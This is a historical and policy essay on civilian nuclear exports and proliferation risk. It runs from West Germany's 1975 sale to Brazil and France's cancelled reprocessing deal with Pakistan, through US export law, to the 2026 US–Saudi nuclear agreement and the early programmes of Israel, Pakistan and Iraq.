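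The United States stopped taking new enrichment orders because its plants lacked capacity, not because of concerns about weapons, but the decision gave other countries a respectable reason to want enrichment plants of their own. One was Brazil, which was buying its first power reactor from Westinghouse and had expected to keep buying American fuel.

The US share of reactor exports fell at about the same time, from 86% in 1970–73 to less than half in 1974–79, according to GAO's *U.S. Nuclear Non-Proliferation Policy* (1980). The fuel shortage probably contributed, but so did better foreign reactors and cheaper loans. GAO found that American non-proliferation policy was one of many factors in the loss of orders in Brazil and Iran between 1975 and 1977.

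### How buyers bargained conditions down

A buyer with several possible suppliers can ask each for weaker conditions. Suppose two suppliers compete for an order worth 10, and a sale by either on weak conditions does 3 worth of harm to the security of both. If both insist on strict conditions, each has an even chance of the order, worth 5 on average. If only one insists, the other wins the order and ends up with 7, while the strict supplier gets −3. If both offer weak conditions, each averages 2. Each supplier therefore does better by offering weak conditions, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if they both insisted on strict ones.

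If the harm is 6 instead of 3, a supplier gains only 4 by undercutting a strict rival, so both suppliers would prefer to insist as long as each trusts the other to do the same. A supplier that expects to be undercut will still give way, because insisting alone would lose the sale without preventing the harm.

West German officials made a similar argument in 1975, when the United States asked them to delay a sale to Brazil until the main suppliers had agreed on common rules. In March their ambassador, Berndt von Staden, gave Fred Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a note defending the sale. In it, the West Germans claimed the "best results possible" from the talks with Brazil, doubted that suppliers would ever agree, and cited the "legitimate interests" of the German nuclear industry, according to the State Department's *Telegram 66020 From the Department of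 State to the Embassy*.

Iklé replied that the sale would make American talks with Iran harder. The United States had refused to let Iran store plutonium made from American fuel, although Iran belonged to the NPT. West Germany was about to let Brazil, which had refused to join the treaty, keep its plutonium subject only to IAEA safeguards and a West German veto on re-export.

Negotiators met again in Bonn in early April. The State Department's *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany* reports that the Germans said Brazil would not buy the reactors without enrichment and reprocessing. The Americans warned that suppliers would come under pressure to offer such technology as a "sweetener" for reactor sales.

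Supplier countries could fear more competition than they actually faced. *From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) cites a press report that Secretary of State Kissinger declined to protest because he thought France would take over the Brazilian contract. But France's earlier talks with Brazil had failed, partly because the French gave no clear answer.

### West Germany's sale to Brazil

West Germany and Brazil signed a nuclear agreement on 27 June 1975. It provided for up to eight large light-water reactors over 15 years, starting with two, and for German help with uranium prospecting, fuel manufacture, enrichment and reprocessing. No supplier had ever sold the whole fuel cycle in one package. Bandarra gives the price as about 12 billion marks, or roughly $5 billion at the time. Other estimates ranged from $2 billion to $8 billion, depending on how many reactors Brazil bought. West Germany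 would also receive 20% of the uranium the partners found.

Brazil had first asked the United States for enrichment and reprocessing technology. The State Department's *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* concluded that repeated American refusals had encouraged Brazil to choose the German alternative. Brazil's military government wanted a secure fuel supply and prestige, and was trying to overtake Argentina's nuclear programme.

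Brazil preferred Urenco's centrifuges for enrichment, but the Netherlands and Britain vetoed their export. West Germany offered its experimental jet nozzle process instead. In this process, a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and a light gas flows at high speed around a tight curve. The heavier molecules drift towards the outside, and a sharp edge splits the stream into two, one slightly richer in uranium-235.

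The jet nozzle enrichment process used so much electricity that Peter Hermes, the chief German negotiator, thought Brazil would find it hard to misuse. Bandarra considers this argument flawed, because South Africa later made bomb material with nozzle technology. The agreement also included reprocessing, which would give Brazil plutonium whatever happened with enrichment.

The IAEA would safeguard everything West Germany supplied, and any plants that Brazil later built with the same technology. Brazil promised not to use any of it in a nuclear explosive, even a peaceful one, and not to re-export sensitive items without German consent. West Germany had also asked Brazil to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities and to promise not to develop nuclear explosives by any means, but Brazil refused both requests. Brazil could therefore run a separate programme without inspectors if it did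 not use German help.

In *Telegram 69772 From the Department of State to the Embassy*, American officials acknowledged that the German conditions were extensive. They suggested further terms in case West Germany went ahead: joint ownership of the sensitive plants, a German say in when Brazil built them, equipment restricted to low enrichment, and a German right to inspect if IAEA safeguards ended. West German nationals got a role in managing the enrichment project, but the agreement gave West Germany no independent right of inspection.

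Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, found that President Ford and Kissinger did not raise the matter in their meetings with Chancellor Helmut Schmidt in May, July and October 1975. Schmidt's government was an important ally in Europe, and Kissinger told its foreign minister in June that the safeguards satisfied Washington.

President Carter tried harder after taking office in January 1977. He sent Vice President Walter Mondale to Bonn, but in April West Germany confirmed that it would honour the contract. In June it announced that it would license no more exports of reprocessing plants.

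The Netherlands had more leverage because Urenco was to supply Brazil's first fuel, and any partner could block the shipment. The Dutch demanded stronger controls on plutonium. Schmidt warned that Brazil might turn to France or the United States if the Dutch held out. In 1978 the Urenco partners accepted a special arrangement for storing plutonium in Brazil under West German supervision and IAEA safeguards.

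Forty-five years after the agreement, Brazil had completed only one of the eight reactors. The country's finances had worsened, and planners had overestimated demand for electricity. The jet nozzle performed poorly, and Brazil shelved the reprocessing plant. Brazil later learned to enrich uranium in a secret parallel programme. The German sale therefore contributed less to Brazil's capability than critics had feared, mainly because the project failed rather than because its safeguards were complete.

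### France's contract with Pakistan

Pakistan began negotiating with a French company for a reprocessing plant in 1973, and the French government approved the deal in early 1976. The plant, reported to cost about $150 million, was to operate under IAEA safeguards. Pakistan had only one power reactor, a small Canadian heavy-water design, and according to the GAO, the United States objected that Pakistan's nuclear programme was too small to justify such a plant. American officials were convinced that Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto wanted a bomb.

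Ford wrote to Bhutto in March 1976, asking him to give up the plant. In August the United States offered Pakistan 100 A-7 attack aircraft in exchange, and warned that Carter, if elected, might make an example of it. Bhutto refused. Kissinger did not want to cut off all military aid and told colleagues in July that "Non-proliferation is not our only objective in South Asia."

The United States had more success with France, the supplier. France at first refused to break the contract, but at the end of 1976 it decided to sell no more reprocessing plants, and it began to delay delivery of essential plans. The Carter administration ended development aid to Pakistan over the deal in September 1977.

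France then proposed co-processing, which would leave the plutonium mixed with uranium so that Pakistan would get reactor fuel instead of pure plutonium. Pakistan refused, and France told Washington in May 1978 that it was cancelling the sale.

Giving up its contract was probably easier for France than for West Germany, since the reprocessing plant was worth only a small fraction of the Brazilian deal. Pakistan had also refused co-processing, which made a civilian purpose hard to believe. American intelligence analysts expected the cancellation to sharply reduce the chance that Pakistan would build a nuclear explosive, but Pakistan was already pursuing uranium enrichment.

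### Whether conditions really weakened

The written conditions on exports did not generally weaken as competition grew. The table compares one of the first American agreements, the Canadian sale to India, and the German sale to Brazil.

| Agreement | Inspection | Limits on use | Sensitive plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Denmark, 1955 | By the United States | No weapons or other military use | None |
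| Canada and India, 1956 | No independent inspection | "Peaceful purposes only", undefined | None |
| West Germany and Brazil, 1975 | By the IAEA, including plants copied from German technology | No explosives of any kind | Enrichment and reprocessing |

India got its terms when it had few other possible suppliers. American rules also had gaps before suppliers began competing. In a speech excerpted in *Findings on Plutonium* (Edwards, 1998), Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, said that American export officials had been "freewheeling" for twenty years. He said a country could come arbitrarily close to a bomb with American materials without breaking any agreement.

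Competition seems to have made suppliers less careful about what they sold. In the 1950s, the United States had published reprocessing chemistry and advised a European reprocessing plant, but by the 1970s it was refusing to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries such as Brazil. Its competitors could win orders by offering that technology.

Competition also made it harder to strengthen safeguards. In 1977, Canada was the only major supplier that required full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a customer's nuclear material. The United States was still supplying ten countries outside the NPT without that requirement. The CIA reported in 1983 that France was offering "less restrictive safeguards" to win sales, though the agency did not specify which conditions France had relaxed.

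An American embargo would not have solved the problem. *International nuclear industry today*, a 1976 article in *Foreign Affairs*, pointed out that the United States no longer had a monopoly on reactors or fuel technology and lagged behind other industrial countries in reprocessing.

### Why countries supplied nuclear technology

The Brazilian sale fits a commercial explanation well. Bandarra found that West Germany made the sale to gain a larger share of the reactor market, to develop the jet nozzle on a commercial scale, and to support Schmidt's coalition, which needed jobs and industrial backing. The government expected the sale to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years.

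Nuclear trade as a whole looks more political. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements from 1950 to 2000. Countries tended to supply their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and democracies tended to supply other democracies. The paper found little evidence that concern about proliferation, or norms against it, determined who got help. Fuhrmann's later book adds that oil importers used nuclear cooperation to win favour with producers. France, for example, sold the Osirak research reactor to Iraq, one of its main oil suppliers.

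These findings do not rule out commercial motives, because allies trade more with each other anyway and an agreement to exchange scientists counts the same as a contract for eight reactors. Fuhrmann's results better explain whom countries chose to help than what terms they accepted. Neither Brazil nor Pakistan was a democracy or a close ally of its supplier, so money explains these two sales better than strategic motives do. Strategy better explains why the United States did not press harder to stop them.

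In January 1976 the United States and six other suppliers told one another that they would require for their exports IAEA safeguards, physical protection and a ban on any explosive use, and would show restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. They did not require full-scope safeguards or prohibit sales of this technology, and each government was responsible for applying the guidelines itself.

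## The US retreat after 1974 and its partial reversal

The suppliers' guidelines of January 1976 were weaker than many members of Congress wanted. In June 1974, less than a month after India's test, President Richard Nixon had offered power reactors to Egypt and Israel. Congress responded that October by giving itself the power to reject agreements on larger reactors by a vote of both houses. It also abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over export licensing.

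The Senate Government Operations Committee, which had learned about the American heavy water in CIRUS, held hearings on nuclear exports in 1975 and 1976. A 1976 amendment by Senator Stuart Symington cut off economic and military aid to countries that imported enrichment or reprocessing equipment without accepting full-scope safeguards. A 1977 amendment by Senator John Glenn was stricter on reprocessing and cut off aid even if the imported plant was under safeguards.

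### Ford and Carter turn against reprocessing

American officials had long assumed that utilities would reprocess their used fuel and run reactors on the plutonium. On 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election, President Ford announced that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as inevitable. He said it should go ahead only if the world could control the risk of proliferation, and he asked all suppliers to stop exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology for at least three years.

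Carter won the election and went further. On 7 April 1977 he put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and slowed the development of breeder reactors. He also promised to expand American enrichment, so that other countries would have less reason to make their own fuel. His administration thought it could hardly ask others to give up plutonium fuel while preparing to use it at home. The sacrifice looked small because reprocessing was expensive and saved only a modest amount of uranium.

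Few allies followed President Carter in banning commercial reprocessing. France, Britain and Japan had less uranium and coal than the United States and wanted to get more energy from each ton of fuel. Japan had just finished a reprocessing plant at Tokai but needed American consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel there. In September 1977 the two governments agreed to a two-year trial using up to 99 tons of fuel. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but American companies still did not build a commercial plant. Cost probably did more than policy to keep the United States out of reprocessing.

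### What the 1978 Act changed

Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act on 10 March 1978. It rewrote section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which since 1954 had required little more than peaceful-use pledges. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington research and advocacy group, lists nine conditions that a 123 agreement must now meet. The table shows the main changes.

| | 1954 Act | After the 1978 Act |
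|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | No requirement for international safeguards | IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in countries without nuclear weapons |
| Duration | Set by each agreement | Safeguards on exports continue even if the agreement ends |
| Forbidden uses | Weapons and other military purposes | Also any other nuclear explosive |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Set by each agreement | US consent for material that the United States supplied or that its exports helped make |
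| After a nuclear explosion or safeguards violation | Set by each agreement | The United States can demand its exports back |

The Act also made full-scope safeguards a condition of individual export licences after a grace period of 18 to 24 months, so it affected countries that already had agreements. The president was supposed to renegotiate those agreements, but the European Community resisted giving the United States a veto over reprocessing. Presidents issued yearly waivers to continue nuclear trade with the Community until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

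A Supreme Court decision in 1983 weakened Congress's power to block agreements. Congress can now do so only through a measure the president can veto, so stopping an agreement the president supports takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. The president can exempt a country from one of the nine conditions, but such an agreement takes effect only if Congress votes to approve it.

### The fight over Tarapur

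India's two American-built reactors at Tarapur became the first major test of the law. In a 1963 agreement, the United States had promised to fuel them for 30 years, and India had promised to use only American fuel and accept safeguards at the station. India argued that Congress could not add a requirement for full-scope safeguards to that agreement 15 years later.

In April 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission split two to two over a fuel shipment to India, and Carter authorized it himself. In May 1980, after the grace period had ended, the commissioners unanimously refused licences for another 38 tons. Carter overruled them. He wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and his officials feared that India would respond to a cutoff by ending safeguards at Tarapur and reprocessing the used fuel. Opponents thought that an exception for the country that had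 prompted the law would leave it with little force. The House voted 298 to 98 to stop the shipment, but the Senate voted 48 to 46 to allow it.

In 1982 the United States and India agreed that France would take over future fuel supplies to Tarapur, with the existing safeguards still in place. Tarapur stayed open and under inspection, but India still refused inspections of CIRUS and its other military-capable plants.

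### Replacing and recovering highly enriched fuel

In 1978 the Energy Department also began helping research reactors switch to fuel enriched to less than 20%. A core needs roughly the same amount of uranium-235 at 19.75% enrichment as at 93%, so switching means fitting nearly five times as much uranium into the same space. Engineers did this by making the fuel denser, and by 1988 they had a uranium-silicon fuel that held 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, enough for most research reactors. A few of the most powerful reactors needed even denser fuel.

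In 1992 Congress limited HEU exports to reactors whose operators had agreed to convert to low-enriched fuel once a suitable type was available. The United States had stopped taking back used HEU fuel in 1988 and did not resume until 1996, which gave operators one less reason to cooperate during those eight years. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that the return programme covered only 5.2 of about 17.5 tons of American HEU abroad.

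The United States also helped remove Soviet-supplied fuel. In August 2002 an airlift took 48 kilograms of fresh uranium, enriched to 80%, from the Vinča institute near Belgrade to Russia. The uranium contained about one and a half significant quantities of uranium-235.

By the early 2020s, the Energy Department counted more than 100 research reactors and isotope plants converted or closed, and about 7 tons of HEU and plutonium removed or otherwise disposed of. The 7 tons include material that other countries had supplied, so the figure does not show how much of the 25 tons that the United States exported has been returned.

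### Leverage over South Korea and Taiwan

American pressure worked much better on two allies than it had on India. In 1971 the United States withdrew about 20,000 soldiers from South Korea. President Park Chung-hee, doubting American protection, started a secret weapons programme. South Korea ordered a reprocessing plant from France and negotiated with Canada for heavy-water reactors, including a research reactor like CIRUS.

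After the Indian test, American officials looked at these purchases more closely. In 1975 they delayed financing for South Korea's second American power reactor, and Canada made its own sale conditional on South Korea joining the NPT. Richard Sneider, the American ambassador, warned that the French plant could endanger the whole relationship with the United States. South Korea ratified the NPT in April 1975 and dropped the plant in January 1976.

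Taiwan already had its reactor, which started in 1973 and was a 40-megawatt Canadian design closely related to CIRUS. Its nuclear institute was also building laboratories that could separate plutonium. In September 1976, under American pressure, Taiwan promised not to reprocess. The next year American officials made it close the relevant laboratories and temporarily shut down the reactor. Taiwan could hardly refuse, because it was building six American power reactors that needed American fuel, and few other governments recognized it.

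These cases are the best evidence that supplying nuclear technology can give a government leverage over weapons programmes. Canada supplied India and Taiwan with nearly the same reactor, but India had its own uranium and reprocessing plant, while Taiwan depended on the United States for fuel. But Taiwan and South Korea also depended on the United States for defence, and Washington threatened the wider relationship as well as nuclear trade. Withholding a reactor loan was useful because it hurt South Korea without weakening its army, but it might have achieved little against a country that did not need American protection.

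The United States also had to maintain its leverage over time. South Korean interest in nuclear weapons revived when Carter announced further troop withdrawals in 1977, and in 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in the early 1980s. Taiwan secretly resumed work on reprocessing. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States with evidence, and the US government made Taiwan close its research reactor permanently.

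### Did denial encourage self-reliance?

Critics of the 1978 Act argued that cutting off supplies would push countries to build their own plants and leave the United States with no influence over them. Argentina is their best example. In November 1983 it revealed that it had secretly built a gaseous diffusion plant at Pilcaniyeu. Argentine officials said they had started it in 1978 because the United States had stopped supplying enriched uranium for research reactors. Argentina had wanted nuclear independence before then, but the cutoff gave it a practical reason to hurry.

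South Africa fits the argument less well. The United States stopped sending HEU for South Africa's research reactor in the mid-1970s, and South Africa later made its own reactor fuel as well as material for bombs. But it had begun building its enrichment plant around 1970, before the cutoff. Brazil also wanted enrichment before the 1978 law, though the United States had strengthened that wish in 1974 when it stopped taking new enrichment orders.

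Denial could also hurt the country that was cut off, as it did India, whose second reactor in Rajasthan was long delayed. Cutting supplies therefore seems to have slowed countries that still needed foreign equipment and to have given determined governments a reason to replace it. Cutoffs did more harm to American influence when another supplier was ready to step in. Stepping in became harder in 1992, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had grown out of the 1970s talks, adopted full-scope safeguards as a common condition of major exports.

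### The exception for India

In July 2005 President George W. Bush offered India full civilian nuclear cooperation, although India still had nuclear weapons and had not joined the NPT. Bush wanted India as a partner in Asia, partly because of China's growing power. India would not accept full-scope safeguards, so its 123 agreement required an exemption from US law. Congress changed the law in 2006 to allow one, the Nuclear Suppliers Group made its own exception in September 2008, and Congress approved the agreement a few weeks later.

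India put 14 of its 22 existing or planned power reactors under safeguards, kept the other eight outside and closed CIRUS in 2010. Supporters pointed out that inspectors would see more of India's programme than before. Opponents objected that imported uranium would free India's own supply for bombs, and that India had got the trade without giving up the weapons that led to the 1978 law. The commercial gain was disappointing. The Arms Control Association noted that no American company had sold India a reactor by September 2026.

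The United States was stricter in the Middle East. In its 2009 123 agreement with Washington, the United Arab Emirates promised never to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, a pledge that became known as the gold standard. Vietnam got an agreement without the pledge in 2014. But according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, American negotiators insisted on a binding commitment to do neither in the Middle East, and talks with Jordan and Saudi Arabia stalled.

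### The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia

President Trump dropped that demand for Saudi Arabia. Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed a 123 agreement on 20 July 2026, and the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, signed it two days later (Davenport, *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, 2026). The agreement lasts 30 years. It envisages American AP1000 power reactors worth tens of billions of dollars, according to The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026).

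Saudi Arabia has no power reactors, and its one research reactor has no fuel yet. It belongs to the NPT and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 2009, as the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation* notes. But its energy minister has said since 2019 that it wants to produce and enrich uranium itself. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would "follow suit as soon as possible".

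Under the US-Saudi agreement, the two governments will spend two years studying whether enrichment in Saudi Arabia makes commercial sense and what proliferation risks it would bring. They would then have to agree in writing before anyone enriched uranium covered by the agreement. Enrichment would at first be limited to 5% uranium-235, and the governments would have to complete a second study before any increase to 20%. The agreement does not oblige the United States to supply an enrichment plant.

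Most of the work of making bomb material comes early, because natural uranium contains so much uranium-238 to remove. Enriching to 5% cuts the number of uranium-238 atoms per uranium-235 atom from 140 to 19. By the standard formula for separative work, which measures enrichment effort, a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its waste has done about 78% of the work needed for 90% enrichment when it reaches 5%, and about 92% when it reaches 20%. The higher limit would therefore matter a great deal if Saudi Arabia took over the plant.

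One option is a "black box" plant, which Americans would build and run without giving Saudis access to the centrifuges. The agreement also rules out sharing centrifuge designs. The Arms Control Association doubts these safeguards would be enough, because information could leak during the study or through Saudi regulators, and a future government could seize the plant. If the study advises against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Davenport cites. Two confidential side letters may contain the details.

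The United States also gave up its demand for an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets the IAEA look for undeclared nuclear activity as well as check what a country has declared. Governments drew it up in the 1990s, after Iraq and North Korea had shown how much ordinary safeguards could miss. It is voluntary under the NPT, but 144 countries have one in force. A 2019 defence law requires the president to justify any new 123 agreement without a protocol. The Arms Control Association took a November 2025 report to Congress as confirmation that Trump had dropped the demand.

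Saudi Arabia will instead have a bilateral safeguards agreement with the United States, which the IAEA will carry out if its board approves. The agreement applies only at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate.

| | Additional Protocol | US–Saudi bilateral safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared sites | Inspectors can request access | No clear right of access |
| Uranium mines and mills | Included | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
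| Centrifuge research without uranium | Included | No access outside covered sites |
| Environmental samples | At specific places and across wide areas | At covered sites |
| Notice for access | 24 hours, or two during some visits | 24 hours, or two if inspectors are already there |

Inspectors could move just as quickly under the Saudi arrangement, but in far fewer places. The arrangement should be reasonably good at detecting diversion from an American-built plant. It would be much less useful for finding a secret plant, and centrifuge plants are small enough to hide.

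### The Abraham Accords and Congress

On 23 July, the day after announcing the agreement, Trump wrote that it was "totally subject" to Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries have recognized Israel. The agreement does not mention the accords, and Saudi Arabia did not publicly accept the condition. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) predicted that the Saudis would wait, because Trump's officials needed to start the congressional review in time.

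The Trump administration sent the deal to Congress without a Saudi commitment to the accords. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) dates the submission to 24 July, but this seems mistaken, because the letter to the House is dated 24 August and the documents appear in the Congressional Record for 27 August. ABC News' *Trump administration sends Saudi nuclear deal to Congress* (2026) reported that the administration still considered the deal contingent on the accords. The text contains no such condition, so Trump would have to enforce one by withholding cooperation after the agreement took effect.

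Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review the agreement, and long recesses do not count. The agreement was therefore not yet in force in early December 2026, though AGSI expected it to take effect by the end of the month. Democrats had introduced resolutions against it in the House in September and the Senate in October, and The Jerusalem Post's *Vote on Trump's Saudi nuclear deal expected before December 13* reported that the Senate would vote soon. The resolution was unlikely to pass both Republican-controlled houses, let alone survive a veto.

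### Is it better to be the supplier?

The US government's case for the agreement is partly commercial. In *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the U.S. Department of Energy promises a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars. Supporters add that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from Russia or China, which ask for fewer assurances. They also argue that the gold standard is a misleading test. Menton (2026) agrees in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, because only two of the 26 agreements in force, those with the UAE and Taiwan, meet the standard.

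Menton is less persuaded by Wright's claim about inspections. Wright suggested that only two US partners had committed to an Additional Protocol, but Menton says all except Argentina and Brazil have. Those two countries also inspect each other through a joint agency.

The argument about Russia and China resembles West Germany's defence of its sale to Brazil, and it is stronger for reactors than for enrichment. Both countries have offered to build Saudi power reactors, but neither has shown much interest in selling enrichment plants, and Russia's state company prefers contracts to supply fuel for a reactor's whole life. A reactor deal without the enrichment study might therefore have kept most of the commercial benefit, though more than a decade of failed talks suggests that Saudi Arabia might not have accepted it.

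Opponents of the proposed U.S.-Saudi agreement worry most about the precedent. The UAE can ask to revise its own agreement if a neighbour gets better terms, and Iran will be harder to persuade to stop enriching if Saudi Arabia may start. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) adds that Washington itself pushed for the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule against supplying enrichment technology to countries without an Additional Protocol or similar regional arrangement. The rule is not binding, so it depends on suppliers choosing to follow it. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons.

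Much still depends on the study. Wright has said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term, and Menton finds it hard to imagine the study concluding otherwise. Former Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz has proposed a compromise of inspections at all possible Saudi nuclear sites and a shared fuel cycle for the region, according to the EFI Foundation's *Moniz in The Economist Assessing U.S-Saudi Nuclear Deal*. The Congress that meets in January 2027, with Democratic majorities, could also try to make exports conditional on an Additional Protocol. Congress attached conditions to exports under an earlier agreement with China, but Trump could veto a similar law.

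## Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and Iran: what civilian assistance contributed

Israel, Pakistan and Iran began their nuclear programmes with American agreements and reactors, while Iraq began with a Soviet reactor. All four later worked on nuclear weapons. Pakistan tested them in 1998, and Israel almost certainly has them but has never said so.

These first reactors were far too small to make a bomb's worth of plutonium in a useful amount of time. Any contribution they made came mainly through their fuel, the people who learned to run them and the institutions that grew up around them. All four countries also drew on other sources, including secret purchases, theft and suppliers that knew or suspected a military purpose.

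### Israel's two reactors

The United States and Israel signed a research agreement in July 1955. A 5-megawatt American pool reactor began operating at Soreq, south of Tel Aviv, in June 1960. The United States contributed its usual $350,000, supplied the fuel and had the right to inspect. The main military risk was the 93% enriched fuel, and there is no public evidence that Israel diverted any of it.

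Israel made its plutonium at Dimona, in the Negev desert. France agreed to build a heavy-water reactor there in October 1957, less than a year after the two countries fought Egypt in the Suez war. The reactor's official power was 24 megawatts. By the one-gram rule, a reactor of that size running on natural uranium for 300 days a year makes about 7 kilograms of plutonium annually, close to a significant quantity. Many analysts believe Israel later ran the Dimona reactor at a higher power. A French company also helped build an underground reprocessing plant beside it.

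Several of the French officials who arranged the Dimona deal understood that Israel wanted to be able to build a bomb, although the reactor was officially for civilian research and Israel promised to use it peacefully. The site also included a hidden reprocessing plant, for which a small country with no nuclear power stations had little civilian use. President Charles de Gaulle tried to end French involvement in 1960. Under a compromise, French companies finished the reactor and Israel completed the rest of the site.

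Norway sold Israel 20 tons of heavy water for Dimona in 1959. Norway obtained a right to inspect as well as a promise of peaceful use, which were better terms than the United States had accepted for India's CIRUS reactor. Norwegian officials inspected only once, in 1961, before the reactor was running. American teams visited Dimona several times in the 1960s, but Israel controlled what they saw and they never found the reprocessing plant.

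The Soreq reactor gave Israeli physicists a place to practise, and some Israelis trained at American laboratories. This experience probably contributed little to the bomb, because Israel already had strong scientists and French laboratories trained people for Dimona. Israel bought uranium abroad, and in 1968 its agents secretly diverted a ship carrying about 200 tons of uranium concentrate from Antwerp. American investigators also suspected that highly enriched uranium missing from a fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, had gone to Israel, but they never proved it.

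### Pakistan's scientists and the stolen centrifuge

Pakistan's first reactor was much like Israel's. The United States provided a 5-megawatt pool reactor, fueled with 93% enriched uranium, that started up near Islamabad in 1965 under IAEA safeguards.

Canada sold Pakistan a 137-megawatt power reactor at Karachi, which started in 1971. When running well, it could make tens of kilograms of plutonium a year, several times as much as India's CIRUS reactor. But it was under IAEA safeguards, and Pakistan had no large reprocessing plant because France had cancelled the one it had agreed to supply. No public evidence shows that plutonium from Karachi went into a weapon.

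Canada stopped sending fuel, heavy water and spare parts at the end of 1976 because Pakistan would not accept the stricter terms it adopted after India's nuclear test. Pakistani engineers then learned to make the natural-uranium fuel themselves. That experience helped when Pakistan later built its own heavy-water reactor at Khushab, without safeguards, to make plutonium for weapons. The Khushab reactor started in 1998, too late to supply Pakistan's first bombs.

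Pakistan obtained the highly enriched uranium for its first bombs through the work of the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Khan had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, and in 1972 he joined a Dutch engineering firm that worked for Urenco, the European enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs and supplier lists, and returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. European companies sold Pakistan many of the centrifuge parts, often legally, because export controls covered components less thoroughly than complete centrifuges. Khan later said that China also supplied a bomb design and about 50 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s.

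The theft from Urenco, a civilian business, was not civilian assistance. Such assistance contributed more to the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, which sent hundreds of young scientists abroad for training during the 1960s. Munir Ahmad Khan, who took over the commission in 1972 when Pakistan's leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, decided to seek a bomb, had trained at Argonne and worked at the IAEA for more than a decade. His staff mined and processed uranium, which A. Q. Khan's rival laboratory enriched. The commission also designed a weapon and tested the design in 1983 by detonating a device without a fissile core.

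Without Atoms for Peace, Pakistan could still have sent students to foreign physics departments. But it would have had more trouble giving them practice with reactors and fuel, or keeping hundreds of them employed in one organization before the government wanted a bomb.

### Iraq and the fuel under safeguards

Iraq came closest to putting civilian reactor fuel into a weapon. The Soviet Union supplied a 2-megawatt research reactor, which started at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, in 1967. Engineers later raised its power to 5 megawatts, using fuel enriched to 80%. In 1975 France agreed to build a 40-megawatt research reactor called Osirak at the same site, along with a second, very small one, both using 93% enriched uranium. Italy supplied laboratories where Iraqi chemists could practise separating plutonium. Iraq had joined the NPT, so it had to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material.

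Iraq's choices were suspicious. It first asked France for a gas-cooled graphite power reactor, a type well suited to producing plutonium, but France refused. Iraq later turned down a French offer of less enriched fuel for Osirak.

Osirak had the same power as CIRUS but was a much poorer source of plutonium because of its highly enriched fuel. To make a useful amount, operators would have had to surround the core with natural uranium to catch escaping neutrons, and even then Osirak would have made less than a natural-uranium reactor of the same power. French technicians were also due to work there for years and would have had a good chance of noticing.

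Iranian aircraft slightly damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor site in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, before its operators had loaded the fuel.

Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, when it went to war over Kuwait. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid had increased the danger. In her account, Iraq had been moving towards a weapons option without a firm plan or much money, but after the raid Saddam Hussein set up a secret enrichment programme with far more staff, away from the inspectors and French engineers.

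Both arguments can be partly right. The raid removed one possible source of plutonium, though a slow and closely watched one. It also gave Iraq a strong reason to hide what it did next. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have started a similar programme without the raid, perhaps after the war with Iran turned against him.

Iraq's secret programme relied mainly on calutrons, which use large magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 atoms curve slightly more tightly and land in a separate collector. American scientists had used the method for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned it as inefficient. The US government had declassified much of the design. Iraq also bought centrifuge drawings and help from German engineers. By 1991 neither method had produced enough material for a bomb.

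After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq ordered a crash programme to build a bomb with highly enriched uranium extracted from the civilian fuel of its Soviet and French reactors, including about 12 kilograms that France had delivered before the Israeli raid. The fuel contained more than one significant quantity of uranium-235. Inspectors checked it about every six months, and the Iraqis hoped to build a device before anyone could stop them. American bombing of Tuwaitha in January 1991 ended the plan before Iraq had extracted any uranium. The IAEA learned the details only in 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel defected.

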